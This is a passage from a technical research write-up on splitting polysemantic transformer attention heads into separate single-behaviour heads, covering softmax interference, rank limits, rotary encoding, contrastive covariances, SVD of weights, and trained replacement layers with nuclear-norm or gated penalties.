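More generally, let $a_m$ be the sum of $e^{s_{ij}}$ over the targets of behaviour $m$, and let $r$ be the same sum over all other positions. The original head puts $a_m/(r + a_1 + \dots + a_n)$ on behaviour $m$. If the new head gives the other behaviours' targets negligible weight, it puts $a_m/(r+a_m)$ there. The new head is therefore too strong by a factor of

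$$1 + \frac{\sum_{l\ne m} a_l}{r + a_m}$$

The factor is close to one when the other behaviours have no strong targets for the same query, so mutually exclusive behaviours are much easier to split. The line-width head looks relatively easy to split because a query is normally only one of a year ending, a later piece of a word or a newline. Head 1.4 of attn-only-4l may be harder, because a token that has appeared before can trigger induction and attention to the previous tokens at the same time.

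There is an exact rule for merging two separate softmaxes, and engineers use it to compute attention over long texts in pieces. Ye, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *FlashInfer*, a system for running language models efficiently, give it in a form equivalent to

$$o = \frac{Z_1\,o^{(1)} + Z_2\,o^{(2)}}{Z_1 + Z_2}$$

Here $o^{(1)}$ and $o^{(2)}$ are the outputs of attention over two separate sets of keys, and $Z_1$ and $Z_2$ are their softmax denominators. *Towards a Unified View of Parameter-Efficient Transfer Learning* (He, Ma et al., 2021) derives the same rule as a mixture with weights $1-\lambda$ and $\lambda$, where $\lambda$ changes with the query. A transformer layer adds its heads' outputs without these weights. To apply the right weight, each new head would need the other's denominator, but heads in the same layer cannot exchange information. A replacement layer could include a gate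 that applies the weights, but its parts would no longer be independent heads.

### Priority logic

A head can also use competition among keys to make a choice. Luger and colleagues point out that a head can follow the rule "attend to A if present, otherwise B" by giving A's keys higher scores than B's. They don't know how often heads do this, because they studied one query and one key at a time, which cannot reveal rules that depend on competition among keys.

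If a head attends to A when A is present and to B otherwise, splitting it into one head for A and one for B destroys that rule. Suppose A has a score of 12, B has 8, the first token has 5 and the other 97 positions have 0. The original head puts 0.981 of its attention on A and only 0.018 on B. If A is missing, B gets 0.924. After the split, the head for B puts 0.924 on B whether or not A is present, so when A is present the two heads together attend to both.

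This error is easy to miss. The new heads match the original well unless the two occur together, and if that is rare, the mismatch barely raises the average error over ordinary text.

One repair is to let the head for B keep attending to A but write nothing when it does, so that A acts as an additional attention sink for that head. This keeps the outputs separate and preserves the rule, but the head for B must then contain the part of the QK circuit that recognises A. If many behaviours compete, every new head ends up with most of the original QK circuit.

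Splitting such a head may also be wrong. If the model relies on B being suppressed whenever A is present, then "A, otherwise B" may be one behaviour with two cases. Competition within a single behaviour does not prevent an exact split. For example, a head that attends to the most recent newline rather than earlier ones can keep doing so after the split, because all the newlines remain in one softmax.

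### Perfect copies that separate nothing

Separate softmaxes introduce errors, so a procedure optimized only to match the original head's output tends to avoid them. It can return scaled-down copies of the head, or keep the shared pattern and divide $W_{OV}$ with arbitrary projections. In both cases the pieces sum exactly to the original output, but they may have nothing to do with the behaviours. These solutions are useful mainly as baselines for testing a proposed split.

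If the new heads all share the original head's attention pattern, well-chosen projections can separate what the head writes. But each new head still attends everywhere the original did, so their attention patterns don't show which head handles years and which handles newlines.

A perfect match is restrictive. Tran, Vo and colleagues (2024) proved in *Equivariant Neural Functional Networks for Transformers* that if the outputs of a set of heads with different QK matrices sum to zero on every possible input, then every OV matrix in the set must be zero.

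To apply this to splitting, we subtract the original head from the sum of the new ones. If the split is exact, the difference is zero on every input. By the theorem, the OV matrices in this difference must then sum to zero within each group of heads that share a QK matrix. The OV matrices of the new heads with the original QK matrix must therefore add up to the original $W_{OV}$, and those of new heads that share any other QK matrix must add up to zero. Tran and colleagues do not use a causal mask, but the conclusion carries over to language models because the last position of a text can attend to every token.

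So if each new head attends only where its own behaviour occurs, the split cannot be exact on every input. The theorem does not rule out a close approximation on ordinary text, whose vectors are a small part of all possible inputs. It also gives no estimate of the minimum error, which depends on how often the behaviours compete and how little each head contributes when its behaviour is absent.

### What rank allows

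If the projections act on the value vector, the OV circuit can be split into pieces whose ranks add up to the original rank, so a head of dimension 64 might become heads of dimension 30, 20 and 14. If the behaviours share some of their input, the new heads need more than 64 dimensions in total, because each needs its own copy of the shared part. A researcher can also give every new head the full 64 dimensions.

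Making the heads too small is riskier on the QK side. *On the Benefits of Rank in Attention Layers* (Amsel, Yehudai and Bruna, 2024) studies a simple search task in which a head must return whichever of several candidate vectors is closest to a query vector. One full-rank head can do this to any accuracy. For heads of a lower rank $r$ in a space of $d$ dimensions, the paper proves that the number needed for a relative error of $\epsilon$ grows at least roughly as $(d/r)^{1/\epsilon}$ when $d$ is large. The bound allows each head to use any rule to compute attention weights from its low-rank projection of the candidates, so a better nonlinearity would not help.

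Adding a second, nonlinear layer reduces the number of heads needed, at least for short inputs, but the new heads that replace an old one must work within a single layer. Induction resembles the search task because the head must match the current token against many possible earlier ones. A high-rank induction head may therefore have no practical equivalent made of low-rank heads.

Amsel and colleagues used random points on a sphere, and real behaviours may be simpler. Luger and colleagues suspect that sums of rank-one heads cannot approximate every real head well, but they think most attentional features might need a rank of only 2 to 6. A cautious approach is to start with new heads of full rank and reduce their rank only while the match to the original head holds.

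### What rotary position encoding changes

In GPT-2, information about position is part of the vector $x_i$, so the algebra above applies unchanged. Most recent models use rotary position encoding instead. It groups the $d_{\text{head}}$ coordinates of queries and keys into pairs and rotates each pair by an angle proportional to the token's position. Each pair has its own speed of rotation. The score is then

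$$s_{ij} = \frac{x_i^{\top}W_Q^{\top}\,R(j-i)\,W_K\,x_j}{\sqrt{d_{\text{head}}}}$$

where $R(j-i)$ is a rotation that depends only on the distance between the two tokens. *A Geometric Invariant of Attention Predicts Head Specialization from Weights Alone* (2026) accordingly treats a head as having a family of QK matrices, one for each distance.

Cross terms now also vary with distance. Two behaviours might interfere when the tokens are 40 positions apart but not when they are adjacent, so one has to check every distance at which either behaviour occurs. Distance can also help separate behaviours. Linking "776" to "1" happens only between adjacent tokens, whereas linking a newline to the previous one usually spans a whole line.

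Rotary encoding also limits how the inside of a head can be rearranged. Without it, one can change the basis of the queries and make the opposite change to the keys without affecting any score. One can therefore move each behaviour into its own coordinates and cut the head there. Tran, Bui and colleagues proved in *Functional Equivalence in Attention* (2026) that, under mild conditions, rotary encoding allows only rotation and rescaling within each pair of coordinates. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (2026) adds that pairs can mix only if they rotate at the same speed, and in the standard design they all rotate at different speeds.

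A head of dimension 64 has 32 rotary pairs of dimensions. Splitting its QK circuit into smaller rotary heads without cross terms requires assigning whole pairs to each new head. If training has put two behaviours in the same pair, this method cannot separate them. One can still apply projections to the residual stream and let every new head keep all 32 pairs, but the heads are then larger and there are cross terms that change with the distance between tokens.

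The rotation acts only on queries and keys, so it does not affect the OV circuit. Tran and colleagues also extended the theorem about sums of heads to rotary models, so a perfect split in these models must reproduce the original scores at every distance.

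## Separating one head's behaviours by hand

The algebra suggests a way to split a single head if we know its behaviours and ignore the possibility that other heads share them. Luger and colleagues regard such a split as a more direct test of polysemanticity than looking for clusters. As of early December 2026, no one appears to have published a split of a real language model's head since they posed the problem in May. Researchers have done some of the steps separately, usually for other purposes.

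### The procedure

1. Collect pairs of positions that show each behaviour, along with near misses where the head does not attend. Luger and colleagues collected the first kind for the line-width head using simple rules about tokens.

2. Find the directions that each behaviour uses in the head's queries, keys and values. Several groups have done this for queries and keys, but mainly for different parts of one job.

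3. Build one new head per behaviour by projecting the original weights onto its directions. Researchers have installed trimmed heads in working models, but they replaced each head with one smaller head, not several.

4. Add a resting score, so that each new head attends to a sink when the query belongs to another behaviour. This is only a proposal, although trained models contain heads that work this way.

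5. Fine-tune the new heads together until their summed output matches the original head's. For a single head, this too is only a proposal.

For step 3, let the columns of $U_m$ and $V_m$ be perpendicular unit vectors that span behaviour $m$'s directions in query space and key space. Let $T_m$ be a projection that keeps the behaviour's part of the value vector. The new head keeps $W_O$ and uses

$$W_Q^{(m)} = U_m U_m^{\top} W_Q, \qquad W_K^{(m)} = V_m V_m^{\top} W_K, \qquad W_V^{(m)} = T_m W_V$$

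These projections act on the head's short vectors instead of the residual stream, so they are small matrices.

The resting score requires adding the term $c\,(g_m^{\top} x_i)(f^{\top} x_j)$ to the new head's score, where $g_m$ picks out queries that belong to other behaviours, $f$ picks out the first token, and $c$ sets the strength. In a rotary model this term would change with distance, so the best place for it is the pair of coordinates that rotates most slowly.

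Most of the published work concerns step 2.

### Comparing matches with mismatches

One can find a known behaviour's directions by comparing pairs of tokens where the head should attend with pairs where it should not. Lee, Belinkov and colleagues (2026), in *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances*, do this as follows:

1. For each query $q$, they take a key $k^+$ that matches it on the feature of interest and a key $k^-$ that does not, keeping other features the same.

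2. They average the matrix $qk^{\top}$ over many matching pairs and many mismatched pairs, and subtract one average from the other:

$$\Delta C = \mathbb{E}\big[q\,(k^+)^{\top}\big] - \mathbb{E}\big[q\,(k^-)^{\top}\big]$$

3. They apply singular value decomposition (SVD) to $\Delta C$. The leading singular vectors give the feature's directions in query space and key space. The number of singular values needed to account for 99% of the matrix's squared size gives the feature's rank.

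Whatever the matching and mismatched pairs have in common cancels in the subtraction, so $\Delta C$ contains only the feature of interest.

Lee and colleagues first tested the method on single heads that they trained on a retrieval task. The head receives 16 items, each with two hidden codes and one of ten labels. It also receives a selector containing the two codes of one item, and it must attend to that item and report its label. The codes have $r_1$ and $r_2$ independent components, so the correct ranks are known in advance. In heads of dimension 8 and 16, the method recovered both ranks as long as

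$$r_1 + r_2 < d_{\text{head}}$$

To check the directions, they swapped only the parts of two items' keys that lay along the directions for both codes. This moved all of the head's attention from one item to the other, while swapping along random directions moved much less. When the codes needed more dimensions than the head had, the head packed them into overlapping directions, and the method no longer recovered the ranks. Projections cannot cleanly separate two behaviours when their directions overlap in this way.

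Real heads may have enough dimensions for many separate behaviours. Lee and colleagues applied the method to Llama 3.1 8B, whose heads have dimension 128. They began with filter heads. *LLMs Process Lists With General Filter Heads* (Sharma, Rogers and colleagues, 2025) had shown that these heads attend to the items in a list that fit a request, such as "find the fruit". Each of five categories had rank 1. Lee and colleagues then used prompts that describe nine objects in labelled boxes and end with a question about where one of them is. The heads that attend to the right box match it partly by its place in the order, which usually had rank 2 or 3, and partly by the object's identity, which usually had rank 9 or 10.

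The rank of 1 for categories is weaker evidence than the ranks for order and identity, because all the queries in one category's set are for the same category, whereas the queries for order and identity varied. If the category queries were identical, $\Delta C$ would be $q$ multiplied by the difference between two average keys, and that product has rank one whatever the head does.

Swapping keys along the recovered directions also moved attention less completely than in the trained heads. For filter heads, it moved only some of the attention to an item of the wrong category. For the boxes, swapping order and identity together moved most of the attention. These heads therefore also use directions that the method did not find.

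Lee and colleagues also divided the scores. They cut each query into a part for order, a part for identity and a remainder $q_\perp$, which gives

$$q \cdot k = q_{\text{order}} \cdot k + q_{\text{identity}} \cdot k + q_{\perp} \cdot k$$

This is exact and has no separate cross terms, because the dot product of each part of the query is taken with the whole key. Someone splitting a head could do the same in step 3 by projecting only the queries, so that each new head keeps any suppression the original applied to its queries. But when two features share directions, the shared part goes to the feature removed first, whereas each new head would need its own copy.

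Order and identity are two cues for attending to the same box, and categories are different settings of one filtering operation, so none of these are separate behaviours by the criteria for counting them. The method should work at least as well on unrelated behaviours, because they are less likely to share directions, but Lee and colleagues did not test any.

### Reading directions from the weights

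Contrastive covariances can only find features that the researcher already has in mind. An alternative is to apply SVD to the head's own weights:

$$W_{QK} = \sum_k \sigma_k\, u_k v_k^{\top}$$

Each rank-one component matches one query direction $u_k$ with one key direction $v_k$. To split the head, a researcher would assign each component to a behaviour. This makes sense only if the singular vectors line up with features the model uses, and SVD by itself doesn't guarantee that.

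Franco, Loughridge and Crovella (2026), in *Singular Vectors of Attention Heads Align with Features*, worked out when they do. Suppose a head should give a high score only when feature $x_1$ is in the query token and feature $y_1$ is in the key token. They proved that training produces a rank-one $W_{QK}$ with

$$u_1 \propto \Sigma_X^{-1} x_1, \qquad v_1 \propto \Sigma_Y^{-1} y_1$$

where $\Sigma_X$ and $\Sigma_Y$ describe how the features on each side overlap. If the features are spread evenly in all directions, these matrices are multiples of the identity and the alignment is exact. If the overlap between features is small enough, the alignment is approximate.

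In a small trained model with 100 features and 20 pairs for the head to detect, every feature in those pairs aligned with its own singular vector. When Franco and colleagues made the features about as uneven as they had measured in GPT-2, the average cosine similarity between features and singular vectors stayed above 0.75, where 1 is perfect alignment. When there were more features than head dimensions, some features had to share a singular vector.

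The 20 pairs had different target scores, which makes the test easier. When two singular values are equal, SVD can return any rotated mixture of their vectors. A head with two behaviours of about the same strength might therefore yield components that each contain some of both.

The evidence from real models is indirect, because nobody knows their true features. Franco and colleagues studied heads in Pythia-160M that help complete sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". One to four components typically accounted for how far the attended token's score exceeded the average of the others. After they randomly rotated the singular vectors, the scores no longer depended on a few components, so the small number is not just a result of a few large singular values. The components that mattered most were often among those with the smallest singular values.

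Anyone who keeps only the largest components could therefore discard a behaviour. Sanyal, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *SVD-Attention*, rank components by a score that also depends on the data:

$$I_k = \sigma_k \sqrt{\text{var}(u_k)\,\text{var}(v_k)}$$

The two variances measure how much real tokens differ along the query and key directions. If every key has the same value along $v_k$, the component adds the same amount to every score, so softmax cancels it no matter how large $\sigma_k$ is.

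Sanyal and colleagues used this score to trim heads and put them back into models without retraining. In Llama 2 7B, trimming the heads in layers 8 to 11 raised perplexity, a measure of prediction error, only from 5.47 to 5.58. Trimming layers 4 to 7, which the score had not marked as redundant, raised it to 8.11. Projected weights can evidently work in a real model if the components are well chosen. To adapt the score for splitting, one could compute the variances separately on each behaviour's examples and use them to assign components.

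Averaging over tokens could cause problems with attention sinks, because a component that distinguishes only the first token from the rest has low variance in a long text, yet the new heads depend on it. With rotary encoding, a component that is the same for all tokens also no longer cancels completely, because it can make the head attend more to tokens at certain distances. Sanyal and colleagues accept this as an approximation, but a behaviour such as linking "776" to the token just before it may depend on that effect.

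Sharma and colleagues came closer to isolating a function within heads. In Llama-70B, they copied filter heads' queries from one prompt to another, so that the model would pick a fruit when asked for a vehicle. They then trained a mask to select which components of $W_{QK}$ to include in the copying. When they copied only the selected components of the filter heads, the model switched to the new target in 76.6% of 512 prompts about objects (a causality score of 0.766). The same components also worked for professions, with a score of 0.752.

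Copying the full queries gave 0.863 and 0.836, but each of those queries was averaged over several versions of the prompt with the answer in different places. Averaging removes information about the answer's position and adds 7 to 10 points, so the chosen components carry most of what filtering requires. But the scores are for all the filter heads together, and Sharma and colleagues did not examine whether the components they left out do a different job. The result therefore supports step 2 for one function but does not demonstrate a split.

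### Learning features from queries and keys

Researchers have also trained sparse autoencoders on the queries and keys of single heads. *Experiments with Sparse Autoencoders on Attention Heads*, the write-up of a two-week project, reports good results for an induction head in a two-layer model. It uses the prompt "Mr and Mrs Dursley were perfectly normal. Mr D", which the model should continue with "urs". The probability of "urs" was 0.89 originally and 0.88 when the queries and keys were rebuilt from the learned features. Removing one feature of the keys, "the previous token was D", reduced the probability to 0.008, and keeping only that feature gave 0.78.

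The same approach worked less well in GPT-2 Small. For head 5.1, the rebuilt attention to "urs" was 0.13, compared with 0.63 in the original. The author also tried to separate three functions of head 9.9: choosing the right name in sentences like the one about Mary and John, recalling a surname after "Mr", and turning names into Twitter handles. The autoencoders found features for first names but none for surnames after "Mr" or for Twitter handles. Many features never activated during training, and the author spent little time on this head, so the result is weak evidence about whether its functions can be separated.

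An autoencoder trained on queries alone has no information about which features affect attention. Jermyn and colleagues tried to fix this with QK diagonalization, which trains the query features and key features together. It allows query feature $f$ to interact only with key feature $f$, so the rebuilt score is

$$\hat{s}_{ij} = \sum_f a_f(q_i)\, b_f(k_j)$$

where $a_f$ and $b_f$ are the activations of the paired features. They apply softmax to these scores and train the features to reproduce the head's original attention pattern. Cross terms cannot occur, so one could in principle assign each pair of features to a behaviour and cut the head there.

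Jermyn and colleagues could not match the original patterns well while keeping the number of active features far below the head's dimension. Around 1,000 induction features accounted for nearly all of the reconstruction, and in the single-head experiments the others were usually inactive. They suspected that rank-one features were too simple and moved on to matrix features, with a dot product in place of the ordinary product. Even if this worked, all the features would share one softmax, so turning them into separate heads would still require resting scores and fine-tuning.

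Kamath and colleagues took a different approach with QK attributions, which split a head's scores into terms for pairs of residual-stream features, plus bias terms and an error term for whatever the features miss. In the "Aunt Mary Sue" example, a query-side bias interacts with general features for names, which suggests that the heads tend to attend to names whatever the query is. Such a term may not belong to any one behaviour, so a split would have to copy it into each new head that relies on it.

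In the same example, Kamath and colleagues saw no strong cross terms between the features for "Mary" and those for the names of aunts and uncles. Attributions can therefore show whether two proposed parts are separable before anyone builds them. But they don't explain competition between tokens, and a researcher still has to look for important negative terms by hand.

Contrastive covariances look like the best choice for a first attempt at a split, because they need no training and directly use the examples from step 1. The weights' singular vectors and QK attributions are more useful for checking what the contrast left out.

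### Using labelled examples as training targets

*PURE* (Dreyer, Purelku and colleagues, 2024) set a precedent by splitting single neurons in image classifiers. For each neuron, it took the 100 images that activated that neuron most and calculated how much each neuron in the previous layer contributed. It then grouped the images by these contributions and treated each group as a "virtual" neuron. One neuron that responded to both lipstick and boars separated into one virtual neuron for each.

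A new image goes to the virtual neuron whose group it most resembles. If that neuron takes the original neuron's activation and the others stay at zero, together they reproduce the original exactly. But a rule outside the network chooses which virtual neuron is active, whereas a new attention head would have to determine when it is active through its own queries and keys.

The same kind of labelling could still provide a target for step 5. Let $B_m(i)$ be the earlier positions that position $i$ attends to as part of behaviour $m$. That behaviour's share of the original output is

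$$t_i^{(m)} = \sum_{j \in B_m(i)} A_{ij}\, W_{OV}\, x_j$$

If an extra "leftover" head takes everything without a label, the shares add up to the original output $o_i$. One could then train the new heads, whose outputs are $o_i^{(m)}$, to minimise

$$\Big\lVert \sum_m o_i^{(m)} - o_i \Big\rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_m \big\lVert o_i^{(m)} - t_i^{(m)} \big\rVert^2$$

The first term encourages replication and the second encourages isolation, with $\lambda$ setting the balance. Without the second term, training could undo the separation by moving the heads back towards scaled copies of the original. The leftover head's contribution also needs to be monitored, because the split has failed if that head produces most of the original head's behaviour.

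### Years, words and line breaks

To separate the line-width head's behaviours by hand, a researcher would first need near misses, such as "776" in "Room 776", the years from 1987 to 1999, and the first line break in a text, which has no earlier line break to attend to.

A new head for handling years would work poorly if it were built only from the obvious contrast, between "776" after "1" and "776" after another token. If both keys are one position before the query, anything the head uses to prefer the adjacent token cancels in the subtraction, so the new head might attend to every "1" in the text. The contrast also averages over all the queries, so it would probably yield a single direction for "three-digit ending" and miss whatever makes the head stop at 1986. Two more contrasts could recover what is missing, one between a nearby "1" and a distant "1", and one between endings up to 986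 and later endings.

Long words may need more directions than years. If the head only checks that one token starts a word and the next continues it, a few directions are enough. If it recognises particular combinations such as "interpret" and "ability", the rank could be much higher. Years and words might also share the directions that make the head attend to a nearby token, and both new heads would then need those directions.

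For line breaks, the values are probably the harder part, because the new head's value projection must preserve the character counts that the original head uses to compute line width. Contrastive covariances of queries and keys don't identify the relevant value directions, so one would have to find these separately, for example by checking which parts of the value vector change with line width.

The resting scores come next. Most tokens in ordinary text belong to none of the three behaviours, so even a small leak at each one would add up to a large total error. Fine-tuning could reduce the leaks, but it could also hide a mistake in step 2 by teaching a new head something the original never did. The error is therefore worth measuring both before and after training.

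Researchers outside Anthropic could start with Gemma 3 1B, a small open model. Luger and colleagues provide HeadVis pages for every head in it. Their released code displays a head's strongest examples and plots its queries, keys, values and outputs, which helps with the first step. The release lacks the tool that lets users type in their own text, so researchers would have to write code to test near misses.

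## Training a wider layer whose heads divide the work

Splitting a head by hand starts from a list of its behaviours, which an automatic method has to find. One way is to train a large group of new heads to match the original output, with a penalty on complicated heads. If the penalty is right, the new heads match the output with the lowest penalty when each behaviour has a head of its own. Researchers have tried two versions of this, both of which replaced whole layers but could be narrowed to a single head.

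The new units are whole heads for two reasons. A transcoder has the same architecture as the MLP layer it replaces, and Luger and colleagues think this can make its features faithful to the original mechanism, though not always. A wider layer of heads has the same advantage for attention. A single head can also do copying, which needs many output directions and would otherwise be split among many units with one output direction each.

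### The attention replacement layer

In 2025, Jermyn and colleagues built an "attention replacement layer", which has many more heads than the original layer and receives the same inputs. They trained it to minimise the mean squared error between the two layers' outputs, and they treated each of its heads as one attentional feature.

They wanted the new heads to have QK and OV circuits of low rank. Rank is awkward to train on, because it changes in whole steps. A common substitute is the nuclear norm, the sum of a matrix's singular values:

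$$\lVert W \rVert_* = \sum_k \sigma_k$$

A matrix that reads two perpendicular directions and writes them to two other perpendicular directions, each with strength 1, has a nuclear norm of 2. Penalising the nuclear norm, which is the sum of the singular values, tends to push small singular values to zero and so lowers the rank.

After studying many penalties, Jermyn and colleagues settled on the product of a head's two nuclear norms, raised to a power $\beta$. Added up over the new heads, it is

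$$R = \sum_h \Big[\lVert W_{QK}^{h}\rVert_* \, \lVert W_{OV}^{h}\rVert_*\Big]^{\beta}, \qquad \tfrac12 < \beta < 1$$

Training minimises the squared error plus $\lambda R$, where $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. In some variants, training also pushes each head to attend to few tokens.

### Why the power lies between one half and one

Jermyn and colleagues wanted the penalty to separate independent skip-trigrams but keep an induction head whole. Each requirement sets one end of the range for $\beta$.

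Suppose a layer implements two unrelated skip-trigrams, each of which needs one direction of strength 1 in the QK circuit and one in the OV circuit. In separate heads, each skip-trigram adds a penalty of $(1 \times 1)^\beta = 1$, for a total of 2. In a shared head, the QK and OV circuits each have a nuclear norm of 2, so the penalty is $(2 \times 2)^\beta = 4^\beta$. Separate heads therefore have a lower penalty when $4^\beta > 2$, or $\beta > \tfrac12$.

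An induction head matches tokens using $N$ directions and copies them using $M$ directions. As a single head, it incurs a penalty of $(NM)^\beta$. If the copying is divided among $M$ heads with one output direction each, every head still needs the whole matching circuit, because any match may require copying any token. Each head then incurs a penalty of $N^\beta$, for a total of $M N^\beta$, which is more than $(NM)^\beta$ whenever $\beta < 1$.

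| $\beta$ | Two skip-trigrams in one head | In two heads | Induction with $N = M = 4$, whole | Cut into four heads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 | 2 | 4 | 8 |
| 0.75 | 2.83 | 2 | 8 | 11.3 |
| 1 | 4 | 2 | 16 | 16 |

The result for skip-trigrams extends to behaviours of any rank and strength, provided they use perpendicular directions. Let $q_1$ and $q_2$ be the nuclear norms of their QK parts, and $v_1$ and $v_2$ those of their OV parts. Then for $\beta \ge \tfrac12$

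$$\big[(q_1+q_2)(v_1+v_2)\big]^\beta \;\ge\; \big(\sqrt{q_1v_1}+\sqrt{q_2v_2}\big)^{2\beta} \;\ge\; (q_1v_1)^\beta + (q_2v_2)^\beta$$

The left side is the cost of a shared head, and the right side is the cost of separate heads. The first step follows from the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, and the second holds because the exponent $2\beta$ is at least one.

The penalty must multiply the norms. If it added them instead, two skip-trigrams would have a total penalty of 4 whether they were in one head or split between two, so nothing would favour a split. The power matters too, because it increases the penalty when a head is replaced by scaled copies. Three copies of a head, each with a third of its OV circuit, have $3^{1-\beta}$ times the original's penalty, or 32% more at $\beta = 0.75$.

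Behaviours that share directions are harder to separate. In the line-width head, years and long words may both rely on the same preference for nearby tokens. Suppose each behaviour has its own QK part of norm 1 and needs a shared QK part of norm $s$, while their OV parts have norm 1 and don't overlap. The penalty is $(4+2s)^\beta$ for one head and $2(1+s)^\beta$ for two. At $\beta = 0.75$, two heads have the lower penalty only if $s$ is below about 2.85. At $\beta = 2/3$, the limit falls to 1.41. A larger $\beta$ separates behaviours that share more, but it gives less protection against splitting an induction head.

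Resting scores also raise the penalty on split heads, because the weights that produce them add to each new head's QK norm. In the skip-trigram example at $\beta = 0.75$, an extra 0.59 per head is enough to give one shared head a lower penalty than two separate ones.

### Computing the penalty and its side effects

Computing nuclear norms directly requires the singular values of every head at every training step, which is expensive. Jermyn and colleagues used a shortcut that works because a head already stores each circuit as a product of two matrices. Kobayashi, Akram and von Oswald (2024), in *Weight decay induces low-rank attention layers*, give the inequality behind it, which for the QK circuit is

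$$\lVert W_Q^{\top} W_K \rVert_* \;\le\; \tfrac12\big(\lVert W_Q\rVert^2 + \lVert W_K\rVert^2\big)$$

On the right, $\lVert \cdot \rVert^2$ is the sum of a matrix's squared entries, which takes little computation. For example, if the matrices are single numbers, we can factor 4 as $4 \times 1$ or $2 \times 2$. The right side is 8.5 for the first pair and 4 for the second. Minimising it therefore gives the balanced pair, where it equals the nuclear norm.

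Kobayashi and colleagues proved that the same thing happens with matrices. If training penalises the squared entries of the two factors, the factors are balanced at every point where training can settle, and the gap between the two sides shrinks exponentially fast along the way. *Loss Landscapes of Regularized Linear Autoencoders* (2019), which Jermyn and colleagues cite for the shortcut, has a related result: the encoder and decoder of a linear autoencoder become transposes of each other under such a penalty. The whole cost of a head can therefore be replaced by

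$$\Big[\tfrac14\big(\lVert W_Q\rVert^2+\lVert W_K\rVert^2\big)\big(\lVert W_V\rVert^2+\lVert W_O\rVert^2\big)\Big]^\beta$$

A nuclear-norm penalty also distorts the weights it simplifies. In a simplified linear network, Kobayashi and colleagues found that training removes every singular value smaller than $\lambda$ and reduces the rest by $\lambda$. They also found that lowering the rank of attention circuits can make a language model worse.

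In a split head, weaker QK circuits would mean lower scores and less focused attention. In the earlier example with 100 positions, lowering the target's score from 8 to 7 cuts its share of attention from 0.92 to 0.82. One remedy would be to use the penalty only to decide which head does what, then remove the penalty and fine-tune the heads that remain.

Rare behaviours are particularly at risk of being lost. A behaviour that occurs at one position in a thousand contributes little to the average error, but the penalty still applies in full to its head, so dropping the behaviour may lower the total loss. Training on extra examples of rare behaviours would reduce this risk, but only if they are already known.

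### What worked and what stopped the work

Jermyn and colleagues found heads in the replacement layer that implemented specific skip-trigrams, and others that appeared to perform induction. The penalty was designed to produce these two kinds of head. But the results were "always somewhat messy", and the team gave no figures for how well the layer matched the original.

They concluded that the most likely problem was poor optimisation, not a flaw in the idea. The loss could take several forms and had several settings to tune, and training large numbers of heads efficiently was difficult. They also had no clear metric for comparing versions. They thought the approach could probably be made to work, though not easily, and turned to simpler experiments. They said they might return to it in combination with their later methods. A year later, Luger and colleagues, some of whom had worked on the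 replacement layer, did not include it in their list of existing ways to decompose attention.

Part of the difficulty may be that transformers are slow to learn where to attend. Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, trained small transformers on artificial tasks with a known correct attention pattern. The loss stayed flat for long periods, then dropped suddenly as heads learned parts of the pattern. In one task, the model had to predict each cell in a row from three neighbouring cells in the row before. The loss stayed flat for longer when the rows were longer, and with 512 cells per row no model made progress within 10,000 steps.

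When Baherwani and colleagues raised the scores of the correct tokens in every head, the flat period shrank to about 100 steps regardless of row length. Someone training a replacement layer could do something similar by adding the original heads' attention patterns to the new heads' scores at first, then gradually withdrawing them. The evidence for this is indirect because Baherwani and colleagues used tasks whose patterns depended on position, and they warn that patterns such as induction may behave differently.

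Adding heads helped on both of their tasks. But when they split a fixed total width of 128 into 128 heads of dimension 1, the model learned one task quickly and the row task much more slowly. Very small heads may therefore be harder to train, even when they could in principle perform the task.

### Gated attention blocks

In 2023, another group proposed gated attention blocks, which add a switch to each head. They designed these blocks to undo attention superposition, where several heads share a rule, in toy models.

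Each head $h$ computes one number from the residual stream at the reading position, the query gate, and one from the stream at the position being read, the key gate. It multiplies the two and clamps the result, so that anything below 0 becomes 0 and anything above 1 becomes 1:

$$g^{h}_{ij} = \text{clamp}\big((a_h^{\top}x_i + c_h)(b_h^{\top}x_j + d_h),\; 0,\; 1\big)$$

Here $a_h$ and $b_h$ are learned directions, and $c_h$ and $d_h$ are learned constants. The head multiplies its attention weight $A^h_{ij}$ by $g^h_{ij}$. Because this happens after the softmax, the gated weights don't have to sum to one. A head with a closed gate writes nothing, so it doesn't need an attention sink.

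The block trains to match the original layer's output, with a penalty on having several gates open for the same pair of positions. The penalty is the "L0.6 norm" across heads:

$$\Big(\sum_h \big(g^{h}_{ij}\big)^{0.6}\Big)^{1/0.6}$$

The penalty is 1 for one fully open gate and about 1.59 for two half-open gates. A plain sum would be 1 in both cases, so it would not favor using a single head. The researchers also fixed the size of the value and output weights, because training could otherwise reduce the penalty by making the gates tiny and the weights huge.

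Their main test used a one-layer model with four heads, trained on five clashing skip-trigrams. Every rule began with token 0, and the current token determined the correct prediction, with 6 following 1, 7 following 2, and so on up to 10 following 5. They counted a head as encoding a rule if the model still ranked the right answer first after they removed any combination of the other heads. In the original model, single heads encoded four of the rules, and the fifth required all four heads.

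They then trained a gated block with eight heads to imitate this layer. Each of the five rules ended up in a single head. The method also worked on a two-head model with three rules, a three-head model with four rules, and models whose superposition the researchers had built in by hand.

It isn't clear that the gates were responsible. The original model had fewer heads than rules, but the new block had more, so an ordinary eight-head layer might have given each rule its own head without gates or a penalty. The researchers did not extensively compare their block with such a layer, or with a gated block trained without the penalty, though they saw improvements from their design choices while tuning it.

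The toy models were also much simpler than language models. They had no MLP layers, layer normalisation or position information, and the researchers knew the rules in advance. The researchers did not study in detail whether the new block used the same mechanism as the original. Many heads in the new blocks seemed to do nothing. The clamp may contribute to this, because a gate stuck below zero receives no gradient to reopen it.

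One reader objected that some tasks may require two heads at once, for example when a model has to copy more information from a token than fits in one value vector. Suppose there are three such tasks and three heads. Heads 1 and 2 could handle the first task, heads 2 and 3 the second, and heads 3 and 1 the third. A clean solution would use six heads, with a separate pair for each task. But exactly two gates are open at a time in both arrangements, so the penalty is the same and does not push training toward separate pairs.

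The researchers accepted the reader's criticism that their method doesn't cover every kind of superposition. A weight penalty such as the nuclear norm could at least distinguish the two arrangements, because a head that performs two tasks has to detect both.

### Applying either method to one head

The objection about copying does not apply to splitting a single head, because a new head of the same dimension is large enough to implement any one of the original head's behaviours.

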